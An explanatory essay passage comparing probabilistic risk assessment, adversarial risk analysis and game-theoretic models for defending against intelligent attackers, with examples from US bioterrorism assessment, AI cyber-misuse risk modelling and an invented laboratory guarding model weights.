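Security analysts often shorten the tree to a formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

In the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. For the thief on the network, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 again. US agencies used methods of this kind to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorists. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that these methods were a poor guide to spending.

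One of his objections is that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose a target faces either skilled attackers or amateurs, and the analyst thinks the two equally likely. Skilled attackers attack with probability 0.8 and succeed with probability 0.8. For amateurs, both probabilities are 0.2. Threat and vulnerability both average 0.5, so the formula gives a 25% chance of a successful attack. The correct figure is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2)/2, or 34%. If a second target has a threat of 0.6 and a vulnerability of 0.5 whoever the attackers are, its figure is 30%, and the formula wrongly ranks it above the first.

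The formula would give the right answer if the analyst used the success rate among attacks that actually occur, which is 0.68 because most of them come from skilled attackers. But an expert asked how hard the target is to break into may well average over the possible attackers and say 0.5.

Cox also objects that scoring risks does not show how to divide a budget. Spending a million dollars to reduce one risk from 10 to 9 is worse than spending it to reduce another from 6 to 2.

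A further objection is that the terms are ambiguous. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give the example of an attacker who waits for a good moment. Suppose his chance of success changes daily and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If he attacks on the first day it is at least 0.2, his attacks succeed 60% of the time on average. If he waits until it is at least 0.9, they succeed 95% of the time, but he waits ten days on average instead of just over one. The target is the same in both cases, so its "vulnerability" depends partly on the attacker's patience.

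Cox instead proposes a Stackelberg game, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each of her own possible actions and then chooses the action that leaves her best off.

### The US bioterrorism assessment

The largest dispute over PRA for deliberate attacks concerned biological weapons. A 2004 White House directive called for an assessment of the threat every two years, and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed one in 2006. It ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the deaths expected from their use in terrorist attacks. DHS then asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method.

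The event tree had 17 stages, starting with how often a group attacks and continuing through its choice of target and agent, the production and transport of the agent, and the authorities' chances to intervene. The National Research Council's chapter on the method, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008), gives up to 350 million possible paths for each agent, though many ended early and the largest tree in practice had 192,928 scenarios. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions, the authorities' decisions and technical failures.

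The committee's main criticism was that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It gave the example of a discovery that completely changes estimates of how harmful an agent is. The assessment's estimate of deaths from each attack would change, but its probability that terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same. The probabilities were also unsuitable for terrorists who could observe American defences and react to them.

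Other criticisms had nothing to do with intelligent attackers. One was that DHS had miscalculated the expected number of attacks in a series. If each further attack gets past the authorities with probability λ, the expected number, including the first, is 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 when λ is 0.9. DHS's formula gave 1.25, and a later correction gave 91. The committee also objected that DHS had divided each agent's risk by the total, making the figures add up to 1. As a result, the published figures would have stayed the same even if better detectors and quarantine had cut the deaths from every agent to a third. These faults would have made an assessment of accidental outbreaks just as misleading, so they are not evidence against PRA.

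The experts had also given ranges for their probabilities, which the committee considered an unnecessary complication. If an expert thinks the probability of an event is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the calculation can use the average, 0.2. This works as long as the uncertainties at different branches are unrelated. It would fail in the example of skilled attackers and amateurs, where a higher chance of an attack goes with a higher chance that it succeeds.

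The committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS (2008) defended its work in a reply to a draft of the review. It acknowledged one mathematical error but said that the error had not affected the results, and that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. DHS also said that the probabilities already allowed for an intelligent adversary, because the intelligence analysts who gave them had considered the terrorists' aims and decision processes.

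An expert can take the attacker's reasoning into account when she estimates a probability, but her estimate applies only to the defences she has in mind at the time. To compare five defence plans, DHS would have needed her to reconsider the attacker's choice under each one, and the five sets of answers would have amounted to an attack forecast.

DHS had a stronger argument against the models that the committee proposed instead. In one of them, the government first makes visible investments in defence, the attacker then chooses whatever will do the most damage, and the government finally uses the resources it has to limit the damage. DHS objected that this attacker always knows which choices will do the most harm, when even the US government could not always tell after years of work on such predictions. The model also needed data on how terrorists perceived the consequences, which DHS said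 did not exist. The committee itself described the model as very conservative, because it makes the defender prepare for the worst attack.

ARA can represent the consequences an attacker perceives, since a simulated attacker can badly misjudge what a pathogen will do. It therefore doesn't have to assume an all-knowing attacker, but the defender still has to find out how such misjudgements are distributed.

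### When the attacker knows more than the analyst

In 2010 Barry Ezell and colleagues published a general defence of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism. As Brown and Cox quote them, they held that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is no different from natural hazards in this respect. Brown and Cox replied that an attacker can do research before choosing, so the choice depends on information that the defender lacks.

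Several participants were defending their own work. Ezell and one of his co-authors had written a survey of expert opinion that DHS used in its reply, and Gerald Brown had served on the committee. The committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, and two colleagues later published a defender-attacker-defender model, which they proposed as a better way to assess bioterrorism and demonstrated on invented data.

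Brown and Cox's main example has two possible attacks. Attack A succeeds with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and both sides know these probabilities. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one attack and cares only about whether it succeeds. Without more information, he picks B, so the defender should protect B's target heavily. But he may be able to find out in advance whether an attack will work. The table gives the expected deaths, using Brown and Cox's figures. In the last column, he picks A if he learns that both would work.

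| Defence | He learns nothing more | He learns whether B will work | He learns whether each will work |
|---|---|---|---|
| B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who plans for the choice that looks best to the attacker before he does any research will be right only in the first case. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, in which she considers every attack probability consistent with what she knows and picks the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. Here she would protect both targets lightly, which would lead to 60,000 extra expected deaths if the attacker has learned nothing. A defender using ARA would estimate the probability that he can do the research. If only the first two cases are possible, she should protect both targets lightly once her probability for the second passes 62.5%.

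Brown and Cox also say that risk in their example is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks, because he will sometimes find that neither would work and stay at home. But without any defence, this research raises the expected number of deaths from 600,000 to 720,000. It lowers the probability of an attack from 1 to 0.72, but raises the probability that an attack succeeds from 0.6 to 1.

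An event tree can represent all three cases if the analyst adds a branch for what the attacker learns and makes the attacker's choice depend on it. Brown and Cox accept that this is possible, but they object that analysts leave it out and have experts guess the final probability.

The other example uses a table of invented records of past attacks. The defender sees only the last row, while the attackers know how elite and ordinary teams have done.

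| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite teams | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary teams | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All teams | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A looks more dangerous in the totals only because elite teams have mostly used it. A defender who relied on the totals would strengthen her defences against A. If that pushed attackers towards B, a larger share of their attacks would succeed, because both kinds of team do about twice as well with B. An analyst who knows that the attackers differ in skill can correct the error by treating skill as a separate variable. A simulation that left skill out would produce the same error, even if it modelled each attacker's decision in detail.

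Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who sees the defender's analysis. For example, experts might rank five attacks by probability. If the attacker always chooses the third, because he expects the defender to be ready for the most likely attack and doubts that the least likely would work, the ranking is wrong as soon as he reads it. If he always tries the attack that the analysis rates most likely to succeed, any ranking will turn out to be right. An ARA forecast could also become wrong if the attacker read it.

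Ezell objected that toy examples do not show how the alternatives would work against real terrorism. Brown and Cox answered, in their rejoinder *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. This is a good reply to the claim that the formula always ranks risks correctly, but it does not show how often the ranking is wrong in practice, or by how much.

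The two sides also disagreed about how well experts can forecast. Brown and Cox cite research by Philip Tetlock as showing that expert judgements about political and military events are slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military system for predicting crises, which had a standard of 80% accuracy. The rejoinder quotes an evaluation of that system, which found that a crude model could come close to this standard largely by predicting that whatever was happening would continue, though it would miss the start and end of every conflict. If expert judgements are as poor as Tetlock's research suggests, ARA is less reliable too.

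Much of the dispute, then, was about threat probabilities that stay the same whatever the defender does. An analyst can meet that criticism within PRA by estimating the threat separately for each defence, and Brown and Cox say in the rejoinder that the value of PRA depends on how analysts carry it out. Even when they do it well, two problems remain. First, an event tree contains only chance events, so experts have to work out how an attacker would react without help from the method. Second, the analyst has to list the scenarios in advance, and an attacker, unlike faulty equipment, may search for one she has missed. ARA shares this second problem, because its simulated attacker can choose only from the attacks that the defender has listed.

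### Putting numbers on AI misuse

Researchers have recently begun to apply PRA to AI misuse. The most detailed example is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation SaferAI. It aims to estimate uplift, which is how much access to a model increases an attacker's chance of causing harm, or the harm he causes. It uses nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They range from amateurs sending phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, to a leading intelligence service stealing secrets from a government or a defence company. The scenarios in between cover several kinds of crime, including ransomware attacks on small and large companies, as well as sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

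For each scenario the researchers multiplied four factors:

Expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

To estimate the probability of success, they divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts hackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining first access or moving from one computer to another. The attacker has to complete every step in the scenario, so a little help at each one can add up. If an attack has six steps and each succeeds with probability 0.7 once the earlier ones have, the whole attack succeeds 12% of the time. If AI raises each probability to 0.8, the attack succeeds 26% of the time.

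The researchers first estimated the four factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using past incidents, threat reports and expert reviewers. They then asked how each factor would change if a model could do harder tasks, measuring difficulty with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), which is central to phishing. For those steps, the experts had to guess from a model's technical skills how well it would deceive someone.

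For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again (a Delphi study). The researchers turned each expert's estimates into probability distributions, drew random values from them to calculate the total risk, and combined the results. For the other scenarios they used language models prompted to act as experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

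The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, than about the probability that a step would succeed. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts but often predicted much smaller changes in the quantities, so their estimates of total risk were lower. They were also more certain, especially about very capable models.

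How much this disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose AI raises the number of attempts per attacker by 50%, the probability of success by 50% and the damage by 10%. Total risk roughly triples if AI also raises the number of attackers by 20%, and rises about twelvefold if it raises that number fivefold. A defender choosing between two equally expensive measures that reduce the probability of success would make the same choice in both cases, because the number of attackers scales the benefit of both measures equally. But she needs that number to decide whether either measure is worth its price.

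Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems available at the time increased the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Their estimates were significantly higher still for AI that can reliably do every task in the benchmarks, and these may now be more relevant because models have improved a great deal since 2025. All four factors contributed to the increase, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. The seven-in-nine result is weak evidence about cybercrime in general, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a difference. They also advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and published them so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements.

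### Capability varies, the defence does not

In this study the attackers' behaviour depends on what AI can do. If k is the capability of the model, the calculation is

R(k) = N(k) × F(k) × P(k) × D(k)

where R is the risk, N the number of attackers, F the number of attempts each makes, P the probability of success and D the damage. This is an improvement on a fixed threat probability, because the forecast allows a more capable model to attract more attackers and lead each of them to attack more often. The researchers also paired small targets with large ones to see whether AI would let the same kind of attacker take on better-defended victims.

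But the formula has no d. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. They also calculate the added risk for a world in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. A developer can therefore use the results to judge how dangerous a more capable model might be, but not to compare safeguards. Murray and colleagues criticise AI companies for relying on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions, because they say nobody can then tell how much the precautions reduce risk. Their own calculation doesn't show how much safeguards on access to the model reduce risk either.

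To fill it, an analyst would have to forecast how attackers will respond to a safeguard. Suppose a model adds 100 units of expected damage a year, and the developer is considering identity checks. Of the attackers who would have used the model, 20% get past the checks, 40% go back to working without AI, and 40% switch to an open-weight model that gives them half as much help. The added damage falls to 20 + 0 + 20 = 40, so the checks prevent 60 units. An analyst who ignored the switch to open-weight models would expect them to prevent 80. If the checks cost the equivalent of 70 units, she would introduce them even though they cost more than the damage they prevent.

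The method has a similar difficulty with attackers who switch targets. The study treats small and large companies as separate scenarios, each with its own attackers. If small companies improved their security, the damage in their scenario would fall, but the method would not account for criminals who turned to large companies instead.

### Bayesian networks and thresholds

Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows showing which quantities depend directly on which others. For each node, the analyst gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In the example of skilled attackers and amateurs, arrows run from skill to both the decision to attack and success. Because skill has its own node, the network gives the correct 34%, whereas multiplying the averages gave 25%.

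*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using such networks to decide when the risk from a model becomes unacceptable. It also reviews the thresholds that AI companies had published. Most described a capability; OpenAI's "high" level, for example, included automating entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Meta defined its thresholds by outcomes, such as large-scale fraud. xAI had no threshold for cyber risk and relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests. The paper found that many thresholds depended only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and had little connection to evidence about actual attacks.

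A Bayesian network lets an analyst combine benchmark scores with tests, incident reports and expert judgement, and revise the risk estimate as evidence comes in. Two incidents from 2025 show why the estimate might need frequent revision. Early in the year, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

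The Berkeley paper uses phishing as its case study. It breaks the effect of AI into more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume, and covers the countermeasures that AI makes possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a new AI phishing tool has spread widely among criminals. She puts the probability of a surge in phishing reports at 0.8 if the tool has spread and 0.2 if it hasn't. If a surge comes, her probability that the tool has spread rises to (0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%.

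Evidence about attackers is harder to interpret when they react to the defender. If reports of phishing fall after a company closes suspicious accounts, the criminals may have given up, moved to another model or learned to hide better. An analyst can include these reactions in the network by drawing an arrow from the defence to the attacker's choice. She then needs to enter the probability of each choice under each defence, which is p(a | d) again. ARA is one way to estimate these probabilities.

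*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and colleagues, September 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, treats much of this as unsettled. For example, guidance under the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is. The report compares the SaferAI and Berkeley approaches and lists open questions about both, including how to choose a model's structure, get estimates from experts and check the results. Researchers from both projects co-wrote the report, so it is not an independent assessment of either.

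According to the report, Bayesian networks make dependencies explicit, but large ones are hard to compute and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. The report also notes that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance. This assumption is reasonable for a reactor because engineers know its parts and operating conditions well. A general-purpose AI system can do many things for many different people, so a list of its misuse scenarios is likely to be less complete.

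### When is an event tree enough?

PRA still has practical advantages. Someone who doubts the result of an event tree can look for the step she disagrees with, and an expert on intrusion can check one branch without accepting a theory of what thieves want. The questions are often simpler too. Incident records may show how often an intruder who reaches a given step copies the data, but they usually don't show how much he would give for it. This advantage shrinks as the tree grows. The bioterrorism assessment needed at least 5,448 different probabilities for each biological agent.

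Results in a common unit are also easy to compare. Murray and colleagues express everything in dollars of damage per year, so a company can compare the risk from ransomware with the risk from data theft. But the comparison is only as accurate as the conversion to dollars, and a dollar figure leaves out deaths and other harms that attacks on infrastructure could cause.

A fixed attack probability does no harm if attackers can't find out about the defence, as the example of the secret detection system showed. If they can, the analyst may still be able to avoid modelling them by using a break-even calculation like the one for the air marshals. In the invented laboratory, hardening the network beats the mixed package by 2 units if attackers don't react. If attacks on the network continued at the same rate, bribery attempts would have to double, from 0.05 to 0.10 a year, for the mixed package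 to be as good.

If the choice depends on the attacker's reaction, the analyst can keep most of the tree and replace only the branches where the attacker makes a decision. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) proposed this for bioterrorism. DHS would model the attacker as picking the option with the greatest expected damage at each decision, use single probabilities instead of ranges for chance events, drop the stages for the frequency of attacks and for repeated attacks, and simplify the estimates of harm. It could keep much of its work on dividing an attack into steps, assessing probabilities and modelling consequences. An analyst using ARA would change the same branches, but would draw the attacker's aims and beliefs from distributions instead of assuming that he wants to do the most damage and knows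 how.

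## How do game-theoretic models treat attackers, and when do they agree with adversarial risk analysis?

Game theorists, like defenders using ARA, work out the attacker's choice from his aims instead of asking experts how likely each attack is. Game-theoretic models differ in how much the defender has to know about the attacker and how much of the defence the attacker can see.

Suppose a laboratory has one investigator, who can review the access logs of only one system each night. A thief will try to copy either the model weights or the research code. If the investigator reviews the system the thief picks, the attempt fails and neither side gains or loses anything. The table gives the results, using invented numbers, when the investigator reviews the other system.

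| Thief's target | Laboratory's loss | Thief's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 60 | 80 |
| Code | 40 | 20 |

### Planning for the worst

A cautious defender can ignore the thief's gains and assume that he will do whatever hurts her most. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game, because it treats every loss to her as an equal gain to him. She may choose her defence at random, and she sets the probabilities x(d) so that her worst expected result is as good as possible:

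max over x of [min over a of Σ x(d) × EU_D(d, a)]

The sum runs over the defender's defences. She needs her own utilities, the outcome probabilities and a complete list of attacks to use the formula, but no information about the attacker's aims.

If the investigator always reviews the weights, the thief can take the code, causing a loss of 40. Always reviewing the code could lead to a loss of 60. If the investigator instead reviews the weights with probability w and the code otherwise, the average loss is 60(1 − w) from an attempt on the weights and 40w from an attempt on the code. Both equal 24 at w = 0.6, and at any other w one of them is greater than 24.

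This schedule keeps the expected loss at 24 whatever the thief wants, provided he can't find out which system is under review that night. If an informant told him each evening, he could always take the other one, and the expected loss would be 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48, which is worse than the 40 from always reviewing the weights.

Banks and colleagues complain that game theory generally produces pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes the most damaging attack, while opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating. The complaint fits zero-sum models well but other games less well, because in those the analyst uses the thief's own gains, and he may not care how much damage he does. A defender using ARA gives up the guarantee to use what she knows. If she is sure that this thief wants only the weights, she can have the investigator review them every night and expect to lose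 nothing.

### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only his own. For a defence d* and an attack a*, this means

EU_D(d*, a*) ≥ EU_D(d, a*) for every d

EU_A(d*, a*) ≥ EU_A(d*, a) for every a

No pair of fixed choices at the laboratory meets both conditions. If the investigator reviews the weights, the thief prefers the code, but then the laboratory would rather review the code, and so on. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise. The thief randomises only if both targets have the same expected value to him. If w is the probability that the investigator reviews the weights, this requires 80(1 − w) = 20w, so w = 0.8. The laboratory randomises only if the thief attacks the weights with probability 0.4, because its expected loss is then 24 whichever target it reviews (60 × 0.4 = 40 × 0.6 = 24).

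The laboratory's 80% probability of reviewing the weights on a given night depends only on the thief's gains. If the code became twice as valuable to the laboratory, that probability would stay the same and only the thief's probabilities would change. To calculate the equilibrium, the defender therefore needs the attacker's utilities and probabilities as well as her own. The usual justification for the equilibrium is that all of these are common knowledge.

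The equilibrium also gives the defender less protection than the worst-case schedule. At w = 0.8 both targets are worth 16 to the thief, so he has no reason to attack the weights with probability exactly 0.4. If he always attacked the code, the laboratory would lose 32 on average. A defender using ARA would forecast his choice instead of assuming the 0.4.

### Security games and random patrols

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits herself to a random schedule, and the attacker studies it before choosing a single target. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, describe the standard form. If c_t is the probability that the defender covers target t, attacking it is worth

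EU_A(t) = c_t × C_A(t) + (1 − c_t) × N_A(t)

to the attacker, where C_A(t) is his utility if she has covered the target and N_A(t) his utility if she has not. Her own expected utility has the same form, with C_D and N_D. He attacks the target with the largest EU_A(t), and she chooses the coverage that leaves her best off after his choice. She therefore needs four numbers for each target, and a limit on how many targets she can cover at once. Analysts usually assume that the payoffs depend only on which target he attacks and whether she has covered it, which makes even large problems quick to solve.

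She can solve the game by considering one target at a time. The thief attacks the weights if w is at most 0.8, and her smallest loss in that range is 12, at w = 0.8. He attacks the code if w is at least 0.8, and then she loses at least 32, so she should make him prefer the weights. At w = 0.8 he is indifferent, and the usual convention is that he then chooses the target that is better for her. To avoid relying on this convention, she can set w = 0.79. The weights are then worth 16.8 to him and the code 15.8, so he attacks the weights, and her expected loss is 60 × 0.21 = 12.6.

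The laboratory has almost halved its loss by letting the thief see its random schedule. Random assignment lets a single investigator partly protect both systems, and it steers the thief towards the system where he will do less damage on average. A fixed assignment could not do this, because a thief who knows it can always find the unguarded system. The random schedule works only if the thief knows the probabilities but not the night's assignment.

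Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard have all used such games to plan patrols or assign officers. Kim and colleagues credit the systems with saving the US government over $100 million, though Milind Tambe, a co-author, helped develop several of them. The figure also doesn't measure how many attacks the systems prevented.

The 79% schedule is sensitive to small errors in the laboratory's estimate of the thief's aims, because it leaves him nearly indifferent between the two targets. If the code is worth 25 to him instead of 20, he attacks the code, and the expected loss rises from 12.6 to 31.6.

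### Attackers who make mistakes

An attacker near that point may also choose the wrong target by mistake. In a quantal response model, he is more likely to choose a better option than a worse one, but he makes more errors when the options are close in value. The usual version is

p(a | d) = exp(λ × EU_A(d, a)) / Σ exp(λ × EU_A(d, x))

where the sum runs over all his possible attacks x. The number λ measures how precise he is. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best attack. With λ = 0.2, an attacker facing two options picks the better one 55% of the time if it is better by 1 unit, and 88% of the time if it is better by 10. Adding the same amount to both utilities leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the formula avoids that fault of the proportional rule discussed earlier.

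If the thief behaves this way, with λ = 0.2, the 79% schedule has an expected loss of 21.2 instead of 12.6, because he takes the code 45% of the time. The laboratory does best by reviewing the weights on about 73% of nights, which makes the weights more clearly attractive to him and lowers the expected loss to 18.8. The Coast Guard's patrol system used a quantal response model.

The formula gives an attack forecast that a defender can use directly in an ARA calculation. She needs values for λ and the attacker's payoffs to compute the forecast, and ARA adds a way to represent her uncertainty about both.

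### Attackers of several types

Game theorists can represent uncertainty about an opponent's aims with a Bayesian game. Harsanyi developed the theory of these games in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III* (1967) for players who do not know each other's payoffs, options or information. Each player has a type, which determines what he wants and believes. He knows his own type, and the others assign probabilities to it.

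When the attacker can see the defence, the defender works out the best reply a*(d, τ) of each type τ and picks the defence that maximises

Σ π(τ) × EU_D(d, a*(d, τ))

where π(τ) is her probability for type τ and the sum runs over the types. To use this she needs a list of types, the utilities and beliefs of each, and the probabilities.

Suppose that the code is worth 10, 20 or 30 to the thief, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, while the weights are still worth 80. If the laboratory reviews the weights on 79% of nights, the first two types attack the weights and the third attacks the code. The expected loss is

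0.3 × 12.6 + 0.4 × 12.6 + 0.3 × 31.6 = 18.3

A defender using ARA would start with the attack forecast. The thief attacks the weights with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and the code with probability 0.3, so the expected loss is

0.7 × 12.6 + 0.3 × 31.6 = 18.3

Banks and colleagues prove that this agreement holds in general for the sequential defend-attack problem. The argument has three steps:

1. The attack forecast p(a | d) is the total probability of all the types whose best reply to d is a.
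2. In the Bayesian game, the defender adds up her expected utility over the types. Types that choose the same attack give her the same EU_D(d, a), so she can group them together.
3. After grouping, the sum becomes Σ p(a | d) × EU_D(d, a), which is the ARA formula.

The two methods score each defence identically, so they recommend the same one. At the laboratory, that defence is to review the weights on about 72% of nights. All three attacker types then attack the weights, and the expected loss is 16.8.

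The proof requires the probabilities over types to match the defender's uncertainty, and every type to choose his best attack. It also assumes that her expected utility doesn't depend on the attacker's type once she knows the attack. If some types are more skilled than others, the two methods agree again once she uses the success rate among the types who choose that attack, as in the earlier example of skilled attackers and amateurs.

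The thief can see the schedule, so he doesn't have to know or share her probabilities, or have a theory of how she chose it. This case therefore doesn't require the common knowledge that advocates of ARA find so unrealistic. ARA offers no better defence to a game theorist who already has the right types and probabilities. It adds a procedure for specifying them, as Banks and colleagues acknowledge. ARA does improve on the choice of a game theorist who considers only the middle type. That analyst would choose 79%, with an expected loss of 18.3 instead of 16.8.

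### When the attacker can't see the defence

The agreement breaks down when both sides choose without seeing the other's choice, because the thief then has to act on what he expects. The solution for a Bayesian game of this kind is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Each side has a strategy that assigns a choice to every type, written d*(τ_D) and a*(τ_A). For every attacker type τ_A, the attack a*(τ_A) has to maximise

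Σ π(τ_D | τ_A) × EU_A(d*(τ_D), a, τ_A)

where the sum runs over the defender's types, and the same condition has to hold for every type of defender. To calculate this, she needs the types and payoffs of both sides, and a common prior π(τ_D, τ_A). This is a single probability distribution over both players' types, which they share and know that they share. Rios and Rios Insua object that the two sides would have to reveal their true beliefs about each other, which is implausible for a government and a terrorist group.

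In equilibrium, the attacker's expectation must match what the defender does. In ARA, the defender is also uncertain about his expectation, which can be wrong. The thief from the earlier example, whose gains are 80 and 20, attacks the weights if he thinks the defender reviews them on fewer than 80% of nights. If she has no idea what he thinks and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, she forecasts an attack on the weights with probability 0.8. Her expected loss is then 40 × 0.2 = 8 if she reviews the weights every night and 60 × 0.8 = 48 if she reviews the code every night. Under ARA she therefore reviews the weights every night, while in the Nash equilibrium she reviews them on 80% of nights.

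If the investigator's forecast is fixed, randomising can't lower her expected loss, because a random schedule's expected loss is an average of the expected losses from the fixed schedules. Always reviewing the weights is better than the worst-case schedule if she puts the probability of an attack on the weights above 0.4. But if the thief guesses that she always reviews the weights, he takes the code and she loses 40, whereas the worst-case schedule would have kept her expected loss at 24. The thief may well learn of her choice if she repeats it for months. She should then treat her defence as visible, and a random schedule can help again.

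The methods can still agree in some simultaneous problems. Banks and colleagues give the example of a two-bidder auction, where a bidder who expects her rival to seek an equilibrium chooses the same bid as an equilibrium analysis would give. With three bidders, the answers can differ, because she may expect one rival to bid high while believing that the other rival expects him to bid low. A common prior rules out such disagreements. At the laboratory, a defender who was certain that the thief was following the Nash equilibrium would put the probability of an attack on the weights at 0.4. Her expected loss would then be 24 under every schedule, so ARA would rate the equilibrium schedule as no better or worse than any other.

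The case for an equilibrium forecast depends partly on the attacker's experience. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, a set of lecture slides, reports that equilibrium predictions are often accurate when players know similar games well, and cites research on play at Wimbledon as an example. In unfamiliar situations, players have to reach the equilibrium by reasoning alone, so the predictions are less reliable. Criminals who open thousands of accounts with AI companies may gain experience like that of the tennis players, but someone planning his first theft of model weights has not had that practice.

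### The dispute over an opponent's probabilities

ARA requires the defender to assign probabilities to what another person will decide. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) explored what game theory would look like if players did this. Some familiar distinctions, such as that between zero-sum and other games, then seemed unimportant, while the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly seemed more important. According to *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017), Kadane and Larkey wanted economists to ask where players' beliefs come from, and to look to fields such as cognitive psychology for theories that predict behaviour. *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998) credits them with the point that players who use all the evidence they have about each other can be rational without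 reaching a Nash equilibrium.

Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected that this ignored the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He thought that game theory should explain how to choose the probabilities rationally, and that its solutions describe what rational play means among such players. He also thought these solutions can help a player form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not completely rational.

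Harsanyi's objection has some force in security. A defender who assigns a probability of 0.3 to an attack that no competent thief would choose will waste money on stopping it. But knowing that an attacker is rational often isn't enough to determine the probabilities. Larrouy and Lecouteux illustrate this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A they get 3 each, and if both choose B they get 1 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 2. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. A player should choose A if she thinks the other will do so with probability above one half, but she can't work out that probability just from knowing that he is rational. Equilibrium also requires the players' beliefs about each other to be correct, which is a much stronger assumption than rationality.

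ARA can use some of the information that Harsanyi wanted to keep. Banks and colleagues show that if one attack is certain to be worse for the attacker than another, under every defence and for all the attacker's utilities that the defender considers possible, the defender will give the worse attack zero probability. She can remove such attacks, then any defences that are now clearly inferior, and repeat, much as a game theorist would. A defence is dominated if some alternative does at least as well against every attack and better against at least one. Banks and colleagues also show that the defender will never choose a dominated defence if she gives every remaining attack a positive probability, because the alternative has a higher expected utility.

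Kadane and Larkey replied to Harsanyi in the same issue of *Management Science*, and he answered with a rejoinder. In *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), Kadane and Larkey argued that researchers often confuse how people should decide with how they do decide, which gets in the way of both good advice and good predictions. A defender wants advice about her own choice and a prediction of the attacker's, so she doesn't need a theory in which both sides are equally rational. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, a comment on the exchange, proposed a middle course in which competitors respond to both rational analysis and other influences.

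Roger Myerson, whom Banks and colleagues list among the later critics, raised a different objection. To predict her opponent, a player puts herself in his place. But he can't choose until he has predicted what she will do, which depends on what a rational person would expect her to do, so she is back at her original problem. Myerson concluded that she has to solve both players' problems together, as a game theorist does. This difficulty does arise when the players choose simultaneously, and users of ARA then have to stop the regress at some point, but it doesn't arise in the basic sequential problem because the attacker can see what the defender has done.

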